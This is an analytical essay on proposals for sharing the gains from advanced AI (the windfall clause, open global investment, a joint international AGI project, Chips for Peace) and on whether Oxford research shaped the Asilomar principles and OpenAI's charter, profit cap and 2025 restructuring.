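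The analyst argued that an investment is worth the money it will pay out, so a promise to give some of that money away must reduce its value by the same amount, whatever the promise's legal form. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably to create a special class of shares at signing and put them in trust for the distributor. These shares would rank last and have little value at first. New investors would at least know exactly what claim already existed when they bought in, but the founders would still bear the cost.

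Accounting might hide that cost for a while. Another commenter, who had asked accountants, expected a company under international standards to treat the promise as a remote possibility that it need not disclose. That makes signing easy, but investors won't feel much goodwill over an obligation they never see. The obligation would also appear in the accounts just as the windfall became likely and the company had the most reason to look for a way out.

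### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Competition also affects safety, the concern behind the common good principle. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an FHI technical report, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; if it doesn't, a disaster ruins everybody.

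A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 would mind a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, safety depends on what the *n* teams know:

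- If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety of μ/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses its lead over the next team divided by *e*.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so a team whose formula gives a higher number is as safe as possible. To see why the last rule holds, suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. The rival could catch up only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by cutting corners, but it would if the leader were any safer.

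The table shows the average risk of disaster with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and so do more teams in these cases. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising result was that information can be dangerous. In the table, most of that danger comes from a team learning its own capability, since a weak team then knows it can win only by taking risks.

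The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and that safety always slows a team down. Miles Brundage questioned the last assumption when he discussed Bostrom's book. The model is useful for showing the role of enmity, which a company can reduce by promising to share.

### Adding a windfall clause to the race

Two teams with an enmity of 1 that know nothing about their capabilities each choose a safety of 0.5, and each has an expected payoff of 0.25. Suppose both promise to donate 20% of the prize, and a losing team values each donated dollar at 50 cents because the money pays for some things its owners care about. The winner then gets 0.8 and the loser 0.1. Because losing is less bad, both teams choose a safety of 0.57, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 43%.

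| Who signs | Team A's expected payoff | Team B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Only A | 0.218 | 0.290 |
| Both | 0.257 | 0.257 |

If both teams sign, both gain a little, unless a donated dollar is worth less than about 44 cents to the loser, in which case both would be better off without the clause. But each team does best if only the other signs, because it then benefits from the rival's promise and keeps its own prize. A company that signs before its rivals therefore gives something up, and its directors would have to make up the loss through reputation.

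One solution is for each company to sign on condition that the others do. A commenter under *FHI Report* proposed something similar as insurance, because any single company is less likely to win than to be ruined by a competitor that does. O'Keefe said that others had shown interest in such an arrangement but that antitrust law might forbid it. The commenter replied that banks had agreed to insure each other's depositors, which governments tolerate because they consider it a public good. The report notes that American regulators accept some joint social projects between competitors. But an agreement on dividing future profits is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, so companies would probably want a government's permission first.

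In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a windfall clause to a race model of this kind to study when companies would join and whether the others could believe them. They found that companies gained from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and joined more often when the race was more dangerous. This makes sense because the clause makes a rival more careful, which matters most when disaster is likely.

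They also found that companies rarely wished to withdraw even after learning each other's capabilities. In the example above, however, the clause leaves the leader worse off once both teams know who is ahead. The leader can still be safer, because its rival minds losing less, but it gives up a fifth of its prize, and its expected payoff is about 9% lower than without the clause. It would want to stay only if the loser valued each donated dollar at 80 cents or more. Whether a leader wants to leave therefore depends on the size of the donation and how much its rivals care about what the money buys. Nobody has measured how much real AI companies would care.

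## Later proposals by the same researchers and their successors

Under the 2020 windfall clause, shareholders would keep owning the AI company but give up part of any extreme profit, as the company had promised. Proposals from 2024 to 2026 change who owns the company, who pays, or what happens to a party that breaks the agreement. Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of work that people do.

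### Buying a share instead of waiting for a gift

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggested that companies developing AGI should sell shares to people and governments worldwide. If one of these companies became enormously profitable, a shareholder in Brazil would profit as an owner, without anyone having to persuade the company to be generous. He thought the world was already fairly close to this arrangement. In mid-2025, investors could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta or the leading designer of AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private, but large investors from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate a stake.

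In his fullest example, a single American company called AGI Corp leads the field with government help. It issues class A shares with one vote each, class B shares with 10 votes and class C shares with 1,000. Anybody could buy class A, but perhaps only citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI could buy the other two. Founders could hold class C. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also invest, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities meant to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part. The American government could still block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

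Under the vote numbers Bostrom gave, which were only an illustration, shareholders could control the company while owning little of it. If AGI Corp issued a billion class A shares and 10 million class C shares, the class C holders would be entitled to 1% of the profits and cast 91% of the votes.

Much of the company's protection against government seizure comes from the self-interest of powerful people. Politicians and rich families who own shares would resist a seizure because they would lose money. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries, and Bostrom suggested a lock that would shut them down unless enough foreign governments kept sending coded messages.

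This fixes two weaknesses of the windfall clause. Shareholders gain at every level of profit, so the gains don't depend on one firm's profits reaching 1% of gross world product (GWP). Companies also have an ordinary reason to take part, because selling shares raises money.

Buying a share at a fair price insures the buyer against being left out of AI's gains, but it transfers wealth to the buyer only if the market has underestimated AI. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of becoming worth $100 trillion and is otherwise worthless. Ignoring risk and delay, investors would value it at $1 trillion today. Somebody who invested $100 would have a 1% chance of ending up with $10,000 and a 99% chance of ending up with nothing.

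### People without savings

This kind of insurance helps people in proportion to how much they can afford to invest. If AI shares rose 50-fold, $20 would become $1,000 and $100,000 would become $5 million. Someone who lives on $700 a year and has no savings to invest would gain nothing.

Bostrom acknowledged this but pointed out that if the United States nationalised AGI development instead, 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake. He compared the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Global share ownership has a Gini of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would have a Gini of about 0.96.

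Open investment comes out ahead, but 0.91 is still extremely unequal. The figure would be the same if 9% of people owned all the shares in equal amounts and everyone else owned none. The ranking also depends on the measure. In an American project with equal stakes, the best-off 1% of humanity would get about 24% of the gains, whereas the richest 1% would get almost half if AI shares were distributed like the world's wealth. Someone worried mainly about a tiny elite could therefore prefer the American project if Americans shared equally, though Bostrom doubted that they would.

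He offered two ways to include people with no savings. Governments, pension funds, religious organisations and charities could buy shares on their behalf, or governments could tax shareholders and spend the money on everyone. Buying shares would work for some countries. Azerbaijan could buy a stake for the girl in the village because it has a state oil fund worth tens of billions of dollars, but Burundi has no comparable fund.

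Taxes would mostly help the host country. If AGI Corp earned $2 trillion in a year and paid 21% of it in American corporate tax, the Treasury would collect $420 billion without owning any shares. A foreign country with the maximum 20% stake would be entitled to $316 billion of the remainder. Bostrom conceded that this is a reason for other countries to prefer a project that several governments own jointly and the United States cannot tax.

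The founders and early investors would gain the most. One commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* said they had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid contributing to existential risk. By the time of that discussion in 2025, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The commenter objected to a plan that legitimised such gains for people who, in their view, had made the world more dangerous.

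A reply in the paper's defence argued for a presumption against taking wealth from people who had invested under the existing rules. It added that governments could still create higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of a country's output. With the $1 trillion threshold, the extra tax on a gain of $2 trillion would be $100 billion. Such a tax resembles the windfall clause, except that the money would go to whichever government levied it.

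Bostrom returned to his earlier argument that a little generosity might be enough if AI produced astronomical wealth. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everybody alive could have about ten solar systems. He did not want to rely on this, partly because rich people might behave differently then, and partly because it would do little to reassure frightened governments beforehand. A shareholding would reassure them more and could weaken the pressure to race. He accepted that this was not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects.

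### Why a company rather than a treaty

Other writers have proposed a government project like the wartime Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, the physics centre near Geneva, or an organisation like Intelsat. Intelsat was a treaty body that built a worldwide satellite network. Its member countries held shares and voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the network and used it. Bostrom thought all three would need a lot of public money and would appeal less to the people who now run AI companies. A laboratory with staff from nearly 200 countries would also struggle to protect its models from theft, and treaties take years to negotiate.

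In a revised version from August 2025, Bostrom added the argument that American law protects property better than treaties. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 and 1944 to continue cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the American army took the land within ten years, after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court awarded compensation in 1980. In American courts, a new statute overrides an older treaty, so the other party has no remedy there. The Constitution, however, requires compensation when the government takes property, even from foreigners.

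The argument is good on outright seizure but weaker on taxation, because Congress could raise the tax on AI profits to 60% without legally taking anyone's property. A pledge not to do so would have the same defect as the treaties, since one Congress cannot normally bind the next. Bostrom also noted that American governments have frozen or seized foreigners' assets during national security crises, and a race for AGI could easily produce such a crisis.

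### A joint project with fixed shares

The most specific plan for an international project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It adapts Intelsat and divides ownership as follows:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other founders would hold 15% between them. They are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
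- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages.
- Countries "in good standing" would receive 10% without paying. Half of this would go to them in equal shares per country and half in proportion to population.

Members would fund the project and stop training the most advanced models on their own. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. A non-member country would be in good standing if it also stopped training such models and did not attack members. It would get cheap access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all trade in AI and products made with it.

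Because 10% is free, this is the only later proposal that gives poor countries a definite share without asking them for money. If the project distributed profits of $2 trillion a year and all 195 or so countries qualified, each would get about $513 million plus $12 per inhabitant. That would be roughly $62 per person in Azerbaijan, $12.40 in India and over $51,000 in Tuvalu. The money would go to governments, so the girl would benefit only if her government spent it on her.

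The $200 billion is more than the $170.8 billion that the 2020 formula would collect on the same profit. The reserved shares would pay more than the clause until profits reached about $2.3 trillion, and less after that, because the clause's rate rises while the reserved share stays at 10%. Unlike the clause, the reserved shares would also pay out on ordinary profits. However, someone would have to finance them. If the project needed $1 trillion and the paying owners covered it in proportion to their holdings, the United States would put in about $578 billion for its 52%, instead of $520 billion.

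Recipients would have almost no say. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, just enough to reach two thirds without anyone else. Azerbaijan would own about 0.03%, far below the 1% of investment that a country needs for a seat on the board.

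The draft treaty also makes it a major decision whether a country is in good standing. The members who would keep the money if a country were not paid could therefore vote to stop paying it, and the country would have no practical way to prevent this. The founders would have better protection against each other, because half the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could switch off the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model.

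Forethought called the membership list unjust to most of the world but defended it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control. The author described the note as a work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The exact percentages are useful because readers can test them, but they are one person's guess at what the United States would accept.

### Benefits in exchange for safety rules

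In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, who had since left OpenAI, turned from companies to governments, proposing an agreement between the United States, its democratic allies and most other states willing to accept its terms. The title alludes to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and cooperating to keep dangerous capabilities away from non-members. The states that would gain most from AI by default would have to contribute to the sharing, and the money or services would go especially to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose from cheap access to models, help with adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash.

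Under this proposal, states that accept safety rules and export controls would receive a share of the benefits as compensation. Governments would therefore have a stronger reason to join the agreement than companies had to sign a windfall clause. The scheme would also work without windfall profits, because states could fund it from ordinary taxes.

The penalty for breaking the rules would be expulsion, which would cut a state off from advanced chips and the systems that run on them. The threat is credible because the United States and its allies produce over 90% of the value in the semiconductor supply chain, but it works mainly against recipients and minor members. If the United States stopped contributing, the other members could not punish it by withholding American chips. Its allies could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, but this would harm them too. O'Keefe suggested procedures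 to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members but did not design any.

O'Keefe also warned that a state might take shared chips or models and then leave the agreement, so benefits should be useful to recipients but hard to misuse after they leave. China was trying to build its own chip industry, and success would weaken the threat of exclusion. The proposal gives no sums and is less specific than the 2020 report about how much anyone would pay, and O'Keefe listed funding among the open problems. A poor person whose government stayed outside the agreement would have no claim to the benefits.

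### Money, models or computing power

In a longer GovAI report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) discuss the choice between kinds of benefit and identify three motives behind calls to share. Some people want faster growth and less poverty in developing countries. Others want those countries to be able to build their own AI. Governments in leading AI states may want allies, customers, or support for their safety rules.

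These motives favour different kinds of support. To build its own AI industry, a government needs chips, data and engineers, not money for food. A family in extreme poverty gains more from cash. An American official who wants to limit Chinese influence would rather subsidise American models than give out dollars that the recipient could spend on Chinese ones.

Access to models is the easiest to provide but reaches the fewest of the poorest people. When the report came out in early 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. No leading developer charged less in poorer places, though OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India later that year. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Governments gave little help. The American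 export bank, for example, approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

Sharing computing power could do more for a country's own developers, but chips are of little use without engineers and steady electricity. Dennis and colleagues noted that a provider can adjust or withdraw access to cloud computing. This would answer O'Keefe's worry about states that leave with shared equipment, because the provider could cut off access after a breach. But the provider could also threaten to do so during a trade dispute, and Dennis and colleagues listed coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing.

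Cash is the most flexible option but the hardest to get. In a summary with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis listed three ways to raise it besides larger aid budgets. Companies could pledge profits above a threshold, as in the windfall clause. Governments could create a global fund, or an "AI Growth Bond" could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

The bond would fill the main gap in open global investment by owning shares for people who cannot buy them. Buying $10 worth for each of 8.3 billion people would cost $83 billion. If the shares rose 50-fold, each person's part would be worth $500, while a crash would wipe it out. Somebody would have to provide the $83 billion, but raising it now would be easier than collecting trillions later from a winning company, under a promise that a court might not be able to enforce.

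Clare and colleagues also raised the possibility that competition will spread AI without any of this. People in over 150 countries had downloaded openly released models, hundreds of millions of times in all, and the price of using advanced models was falling fast. This is a serious objection to subsidising access but a much weaker one to sharing money, because access to a cheap model does not replace the wages of a worker who loses her job to it.

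Later work has not settled who should pay. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, used the windfall clause as their example of sharing gains deliberately rather than leaving it to markets. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that AI's present course could exclude billions of people, especially in poorer countries.

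### The missing distributor

The Windfall Trust, a later organisation, could serve as the distributor that the 2020 windfall clause lacked, and critics could examine its rules before much money was at stake. It could also hold shares of the kind Bostrom wanted charities to own. A 1% stake in a company that distributed $2 trillion a year would bring in $20 billion, or $2.40 for each person alive, and the payments would not depend on a windfall threshold.

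A trust can distribute only what it has received or can legally demand. The existence of an organisation with this name is not evidence that a company has promised it anything.

The table uses the Windfall Trust as O'Keefe and colleagues sketched it in 2020, because the clause alone does not specify who receives the money.

| Proposal | Owner | Payer | Recipient | Enforcement | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
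| Windfall clause with a trust (2020) | Existing shareholders | A company that signs and earns over 0.1% of GWP | Every person, or every adult, equally | A contract that the trust can take to court | Exact rates, no contract wording |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | Existing owners | Member states that gain most from AI | Member states, especially poorer ones | Expulsion and loss of advanced chips | Three commitments, no sums |
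| GovAI's options (2025) | Existing owners, or partly a fund that buys shares | Companies, governments or donors | Mainly people, firms and governments in poorer countries | Depends on the option | Many examples, no sums for a global scheme |
| Open global investment (2025) | Shareholders around the world | The company, through dividends and share value | Whoever bought shares, and taxpayers' governments | Property law and the self-interest of powerful shareholders | Illustrative share classes and a 20% limit, no draft charter |
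| Joint AGI project (2026) | United States 52%, other founders 15%, buyers 23%, countries in good standing 10% | Members fund it, and the project pays out profits | Its owners, including governments that paid nothing | Treaty, trade exclusion and shared control of data centres | Exact shares, voting rules and a plain-English draft treaty |

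## Influence on AI principles and company charters

In 2018 OpenAI announced that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Bostrom had asked AI developers for a very similar promise four years earlier. That might be influence, but people talked about the good of humanity long before either of them, and a company that wants good engineers and light regulation would probably promise something of the kind anyway. Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence:

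- Shared wording: a later text repeats an unusual phrase from an earlier one.
- Citation: the later writers name the earlier work, or say afterwards that they drew on it.
- People in common: somebody who knew the earlier work helped to write the later text, or worked closely with those who did.
- Order in time: the earlier idea already existed when the later writers were drafting.

A claim that a proposal influenced a charter or set of principles fails if the proposal came later, whatever the other tests show. An earlier date alone is almost no evidence of influence, since everything written after 2014 comes after *Superintelligence*.

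The windfall clause meets all four criteria. O'Keefe took the name from Bostrom's book, and he told the Future of Life Institute that the clause was a way to check whether a company follows the common good principle. No company's charter has as clear a link to the principle.

### What Oxford claimed for itself

For the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), Oxford's philosophers submitted *AI*, a five-page case study of FHI's work from 2014 to 2020. The REF is a national assessment that helps decide how much public money British universities get. It graded them partly on what their research had changed outside academia, so Oxford had a financial reason to look for influence.

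In its case study, Oxford listed the vector field paper and the short version of the windfall report among six pieces of underlying research, but did not claim that either had any effect. Most of the case study is about *Superintelligence* as a warning of danger. The book had sold over 250,000 copies in 31 languages, and Oxford put its total audience at more than 7 million people.

Some claims of influence on companies and other institutions are better supported than others. Oxford wrote that FHI researchers had worked closely with staff at Google DeepMind, the Bank of England, a group of senior financiers called the G30 and a Chinese technology congress, and had contributed to their emerging policies on AI. The evidence is one talk or seminar by Bostrom at each, which does not show that any of them changed a policy afterwards.

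The claim about OpenAI has better support. In April 2020 OpenAI led a report, with contributions from FHI researchers, on how outsiders could verify what AI developers say about their systems. OpenAI announced that it would adopt several of the recommendations. These covered matters such as outside audits and incident reports, not who gains from AI. Oxford described the contributors as FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage", but its staff list shows that Brundage left FHI in August 2018. By 2020 he worked at OpenAI, so the company was partly taking advice from its own employee.

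The best evidence in Oxford's case study concerns Open Philanthropy, a funder that had committed about $115 million since 2015 to work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended Bostrom's book when it explained that decision, and its chief executive named the book as one of the things that had convinced him. But the money went to making AI safe, and the case study doesn't connect it to sharing the gains from AI.

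Readers may reasonably disagree about how much Oxford's omission of the three sharing proposals shows about their influence. The windfall report was less than a year old when the assessment period ended, and universities had only about 750 words to describe their impact. The common good principle had been in print for six years, and Oxford did not mention the one clear case of someone copying it.

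### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, executives and philosophers to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to look for principles they could agree on. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 that resulted, the last of which is headed "Common Good".

The table compares its wording with Bostrom's and with the two documents in which OpenAI described its purpose, the 2015 founding statement and the April 2018 Charter.

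| | Bostrom, 2014 | OpenAI, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 | OpenAI Charter, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people would build | Superintelligence | "digital intelligence" | "Superintelligence" | Artificial general intelligence |
| Limit on building it | "only" | None | "only" | None |
| Who should gain | "all of humanity" | "humanity as a whole" | "all humanity rather than one state or organization" | "all of humanity" |
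| Which values it should serve | "widely shared ethical ideals" | "individual human wills" | "widely shared ethical ideals" | None named |

The Asilomar principle almost certainly draws on Bostrom's sentence. Both contain the phrase "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and the principle's heading is Bostrom's name for the idea. The drafters swapped the two halves of his sentence and added "rather than one state or organization".

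The added phrase improves on Bostrom's wording. A project that enriched a thousand investors and gave everyone else a dollar would literally fit his wording, but it would be much harder to describe as a project for all humanity *rather than* for one organisation. The phrase still leaves open how large anyone's share should be.

The drafters named no source for this or any other principle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers reviewed existing reports, compiled a long list of views, condensed it, and surveyed attendees before the conference. Small groups then rewrote the list at the conference, and at least 90% of the participants supported each principle in the final version. Bostrom's sentence could have been added to the list at any of these stages.

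He was certainly there. The Future of Humanity Institute recorded that he and two colleagues, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave presentations, and that the first version of the vector field paper was already out. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also lists him on a panel about superintelligence with Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The wording, the people and the dates all fit, so the missing citation hardly matters. This is the clearest case of Oxford's influence on a text that its researchers did not write.

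However, this influence is on a declaration, and signing it requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to a particular act. By 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed it, according to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). They signed all 23 principles at once, so nobody can tell how many of them had thought about the last one.

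Two other Asilomar principles are closer to the question of how to share AI's gains. "Shared Benefit" says that AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and "Shared Prosperity" says that AI's economic gains should be shared broadly "to benefit all of humanity". Both apply to AI in general, and neither contains a phrase that suggests an Oxford source. "As many people as possible" is also weaker than the vector field paper's goal of universal benefit, because a company could exclude people by deciding that reaching them wasn't possible at a reasonable cost.

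Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, collected reactions to the shared benefit principle. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene liked it because people would be agreeing that the technology was not a private good before anyone knew who would get it. Bostrom had made almost the same argument for early commitment. John Havens, who ran an engineering association's initiative on AI ethics, worried that the principle would come to mean whatever benefit each person could afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that a rule about benefiting the greatest number might excuse severe harm to a few.

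Someone could easily think of Greene's argument without having read Bostrom, and other supporters had their own reasons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought that a more equal world would contain fewer people inclined to misuse AI, an argument that does not appear in any of the Oxford proposals. Another signatory, Dan Weld, was far more worried about lost jobs and the need for a basic income than about runaway machines. Many people were already worried about automation and inequality by 2017, so the evidence that Oxford shaped these two principles is weak.

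### OpenAI's founding statement and Charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to make AI benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders believed that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. Musk, one of the two co-chairs, had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, which was published about 17 months before OpenAI's founding.

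The wording isn't evidence of Bostrom's influence. His "widely shared ethical ideals" concern what people agree on, while OpenAI's founders wanted AI to extend each individual's will "in the spirit of liberty", which requires little agreement. They also planned to share different things. As a nonprofit with no products, OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so it promised to publish its research and share its patents. Bostrom's book may have made the founders worry about who would control AI, but there is no sign that they took their answer from it.

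OpenAI's 2015 position was in one respect more demanding than any of the Oxford proposals. Its tax filing for 2016 said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". An even distribution would give a girl in Azerbaijan as much as a Californian, whereas universal benefit would guarantee her only some share.

OpenAI's Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported on 10 April 2018, has the heading "Broadly distributed benefits" but does not use the word "evenly". OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also declared that its primary fiduciary duty, the kind a trustee owes to a beneficiary, was to humanity, though the word "fiduciary" adds less than it seems to because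 humanity can't sue.

The Charter resembles Oxford's work most closely on competition. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to success first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013, more teams usually made disaster more likely, and a merger of the last two teams would end the race. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, but its commitment is still far more specific than anything in the common good principle.

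OpenAI also expected safety concerns to make it publish less in future. Fifteen months earlier, at Asilomar, Bostrom had told developers to prepare for such a change.

OpenAI wrote that many people inside and outside the organisation had commented on the Charter, but did not name them. Brundage was still at FHI when it came out and moved to OpenAI later. In February 2018, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI with Brundage, Dafoe and Garfinkel, among others, so the two groups were plainly in contact. The evidence that Oxford shaped the Charter's position on races is fairly good, though circumstantial. It is weaker for the promise about benefits, because "all of humanity" is an ordinary phrase and the Charter lacks the distinctive parts of Bostrom's sentence.

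Influence could also have run from OpenAI to Oxford. OpenAI was one of five funders of the windfall research, alongside Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. On the report's title page, O'Keefe gave an openai.com address for correspondence. A month after publication, he told the Future of Life Institute that his job at OpenAI included thinking about what to do with the surplus from artificial general intelligence. Similarities between OpenAI's policies and Oxford's work after about 2018 therefore aren't enough to establish who influenced whom.

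### The profit cap

Nonprofits can't sell shares, and by 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit's board would control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and anything beyond it would belong to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower limits in later rounds.

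A fund that put $10 million into the first round would have had its payout capped at $1 billion. It would have kept all of a $300 million payout, but if its stake had been worth $5 billion, it would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $4 billion. An investment had to grow by about 36% a year to reach the cap in 15 years, so the cap affected only extremely successful investments.

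Bostrom's 2014 version of the windfall clause and OpenAI's capped-profit structure both put a ceiling on profits. Bostrom proposed a fixed yearly sum, with the excess divided equally among everyone alive. OpenAI based its cap on the size of each investment and sent the excess to its own nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky also linked the two groups, since he sat on the nonprofit's board and his foundation had paid for much of FHI's work. But OpenAI credited nobody, and wrote that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. Investors and charities have reasons of their own to agree on caps, so the evidence that the idea came from Oxford is weak.

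The 2020 windfall report can't have been the source of OpenAI's profit cap, because OpenAI announced the cap ten months before the report appeared, and O'Keefe and colleagues cited it as an existing arrangement. O'Keefe had been researching the law at FHI in the summer of 2018 and could have discussed it with people at OpenAI, but there is no known record of such a conversation.

OpenAI tried to protect the arrangement. Investors and employees signed agreements stating, in a large purple box, that the Charter came before their financial interests. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts. But OpenAI also wrote that it might update the structure as the world changed. The nonprofit that stood to receive the excess also controlled the company, so it could agree to a change on behalf of both sides. Under a windfall clause, the company would owe the money to an outsider.

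### The restructuring of 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, Fortune (2025) reported. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares with no limit on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%.

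A fixed percentage pays the nonprofit even if the company is only moderately successful, when a cap on investors' returns would pay it nothing, but the cap pays far more if the company is extremely successful. The table uses a made-up total of $1 trillion for investors' capped claims and leaves out new shares and tax.

| Total value that the company pays to its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
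|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The Oxford researchers were worried about what would happen if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Most of the money that would have gone to the nonprofit under the old arrangement would then go to shareholders. If OpenAI never became that valuable, the Foundation would do better under the new arrangement.

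OpenAI responded by giving the Foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets "significant additional equity". A tenfold rise in 15 years is about 17% a year, a much lower threshold than the one for the old cap. OpenAI did not publish the number of shares, so the warrant cannot be valued. In the table's $5 trillion case, about ten times the 2025 valuation, the Foundation would need to own 80% of the company to match what it would have received under the cap.

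Critics thought the nonprofit had sold too cheaply. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that it had previously held most of the claims on future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion, and complained that nobody knew what "significant" meant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported his view that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares. How fair the 26% stake was depends on how likely an enormous success was in 2025. Someone who thought such a success very unlikely could reasonably prefer a quarter of the company now.

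OpenAI's wish to satisfy regulators explains the warrant at least as well as the influence of the 2020 Oxford report does. Warrants are common in corporate finance, and OpenAI needed California's attorney general not to object to the deal. The warrant does resemble the report's convertible bonds, and its trigger is the company's market value, which O'Keefe preferred to profits as a measure. He had also worked at OpenAI, though he had left by 2024.

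The conditions that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI protect the mission more than the money. While the Foundation holds its special class of shares, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the article that states the mission or to sell a material part of the business. OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would start with $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. That is about $3 for each person alive, and the Foundation will choose the projects, so the commitment resembles the expert-run fund in the windfall report more than the trust that would pay everybody equally.

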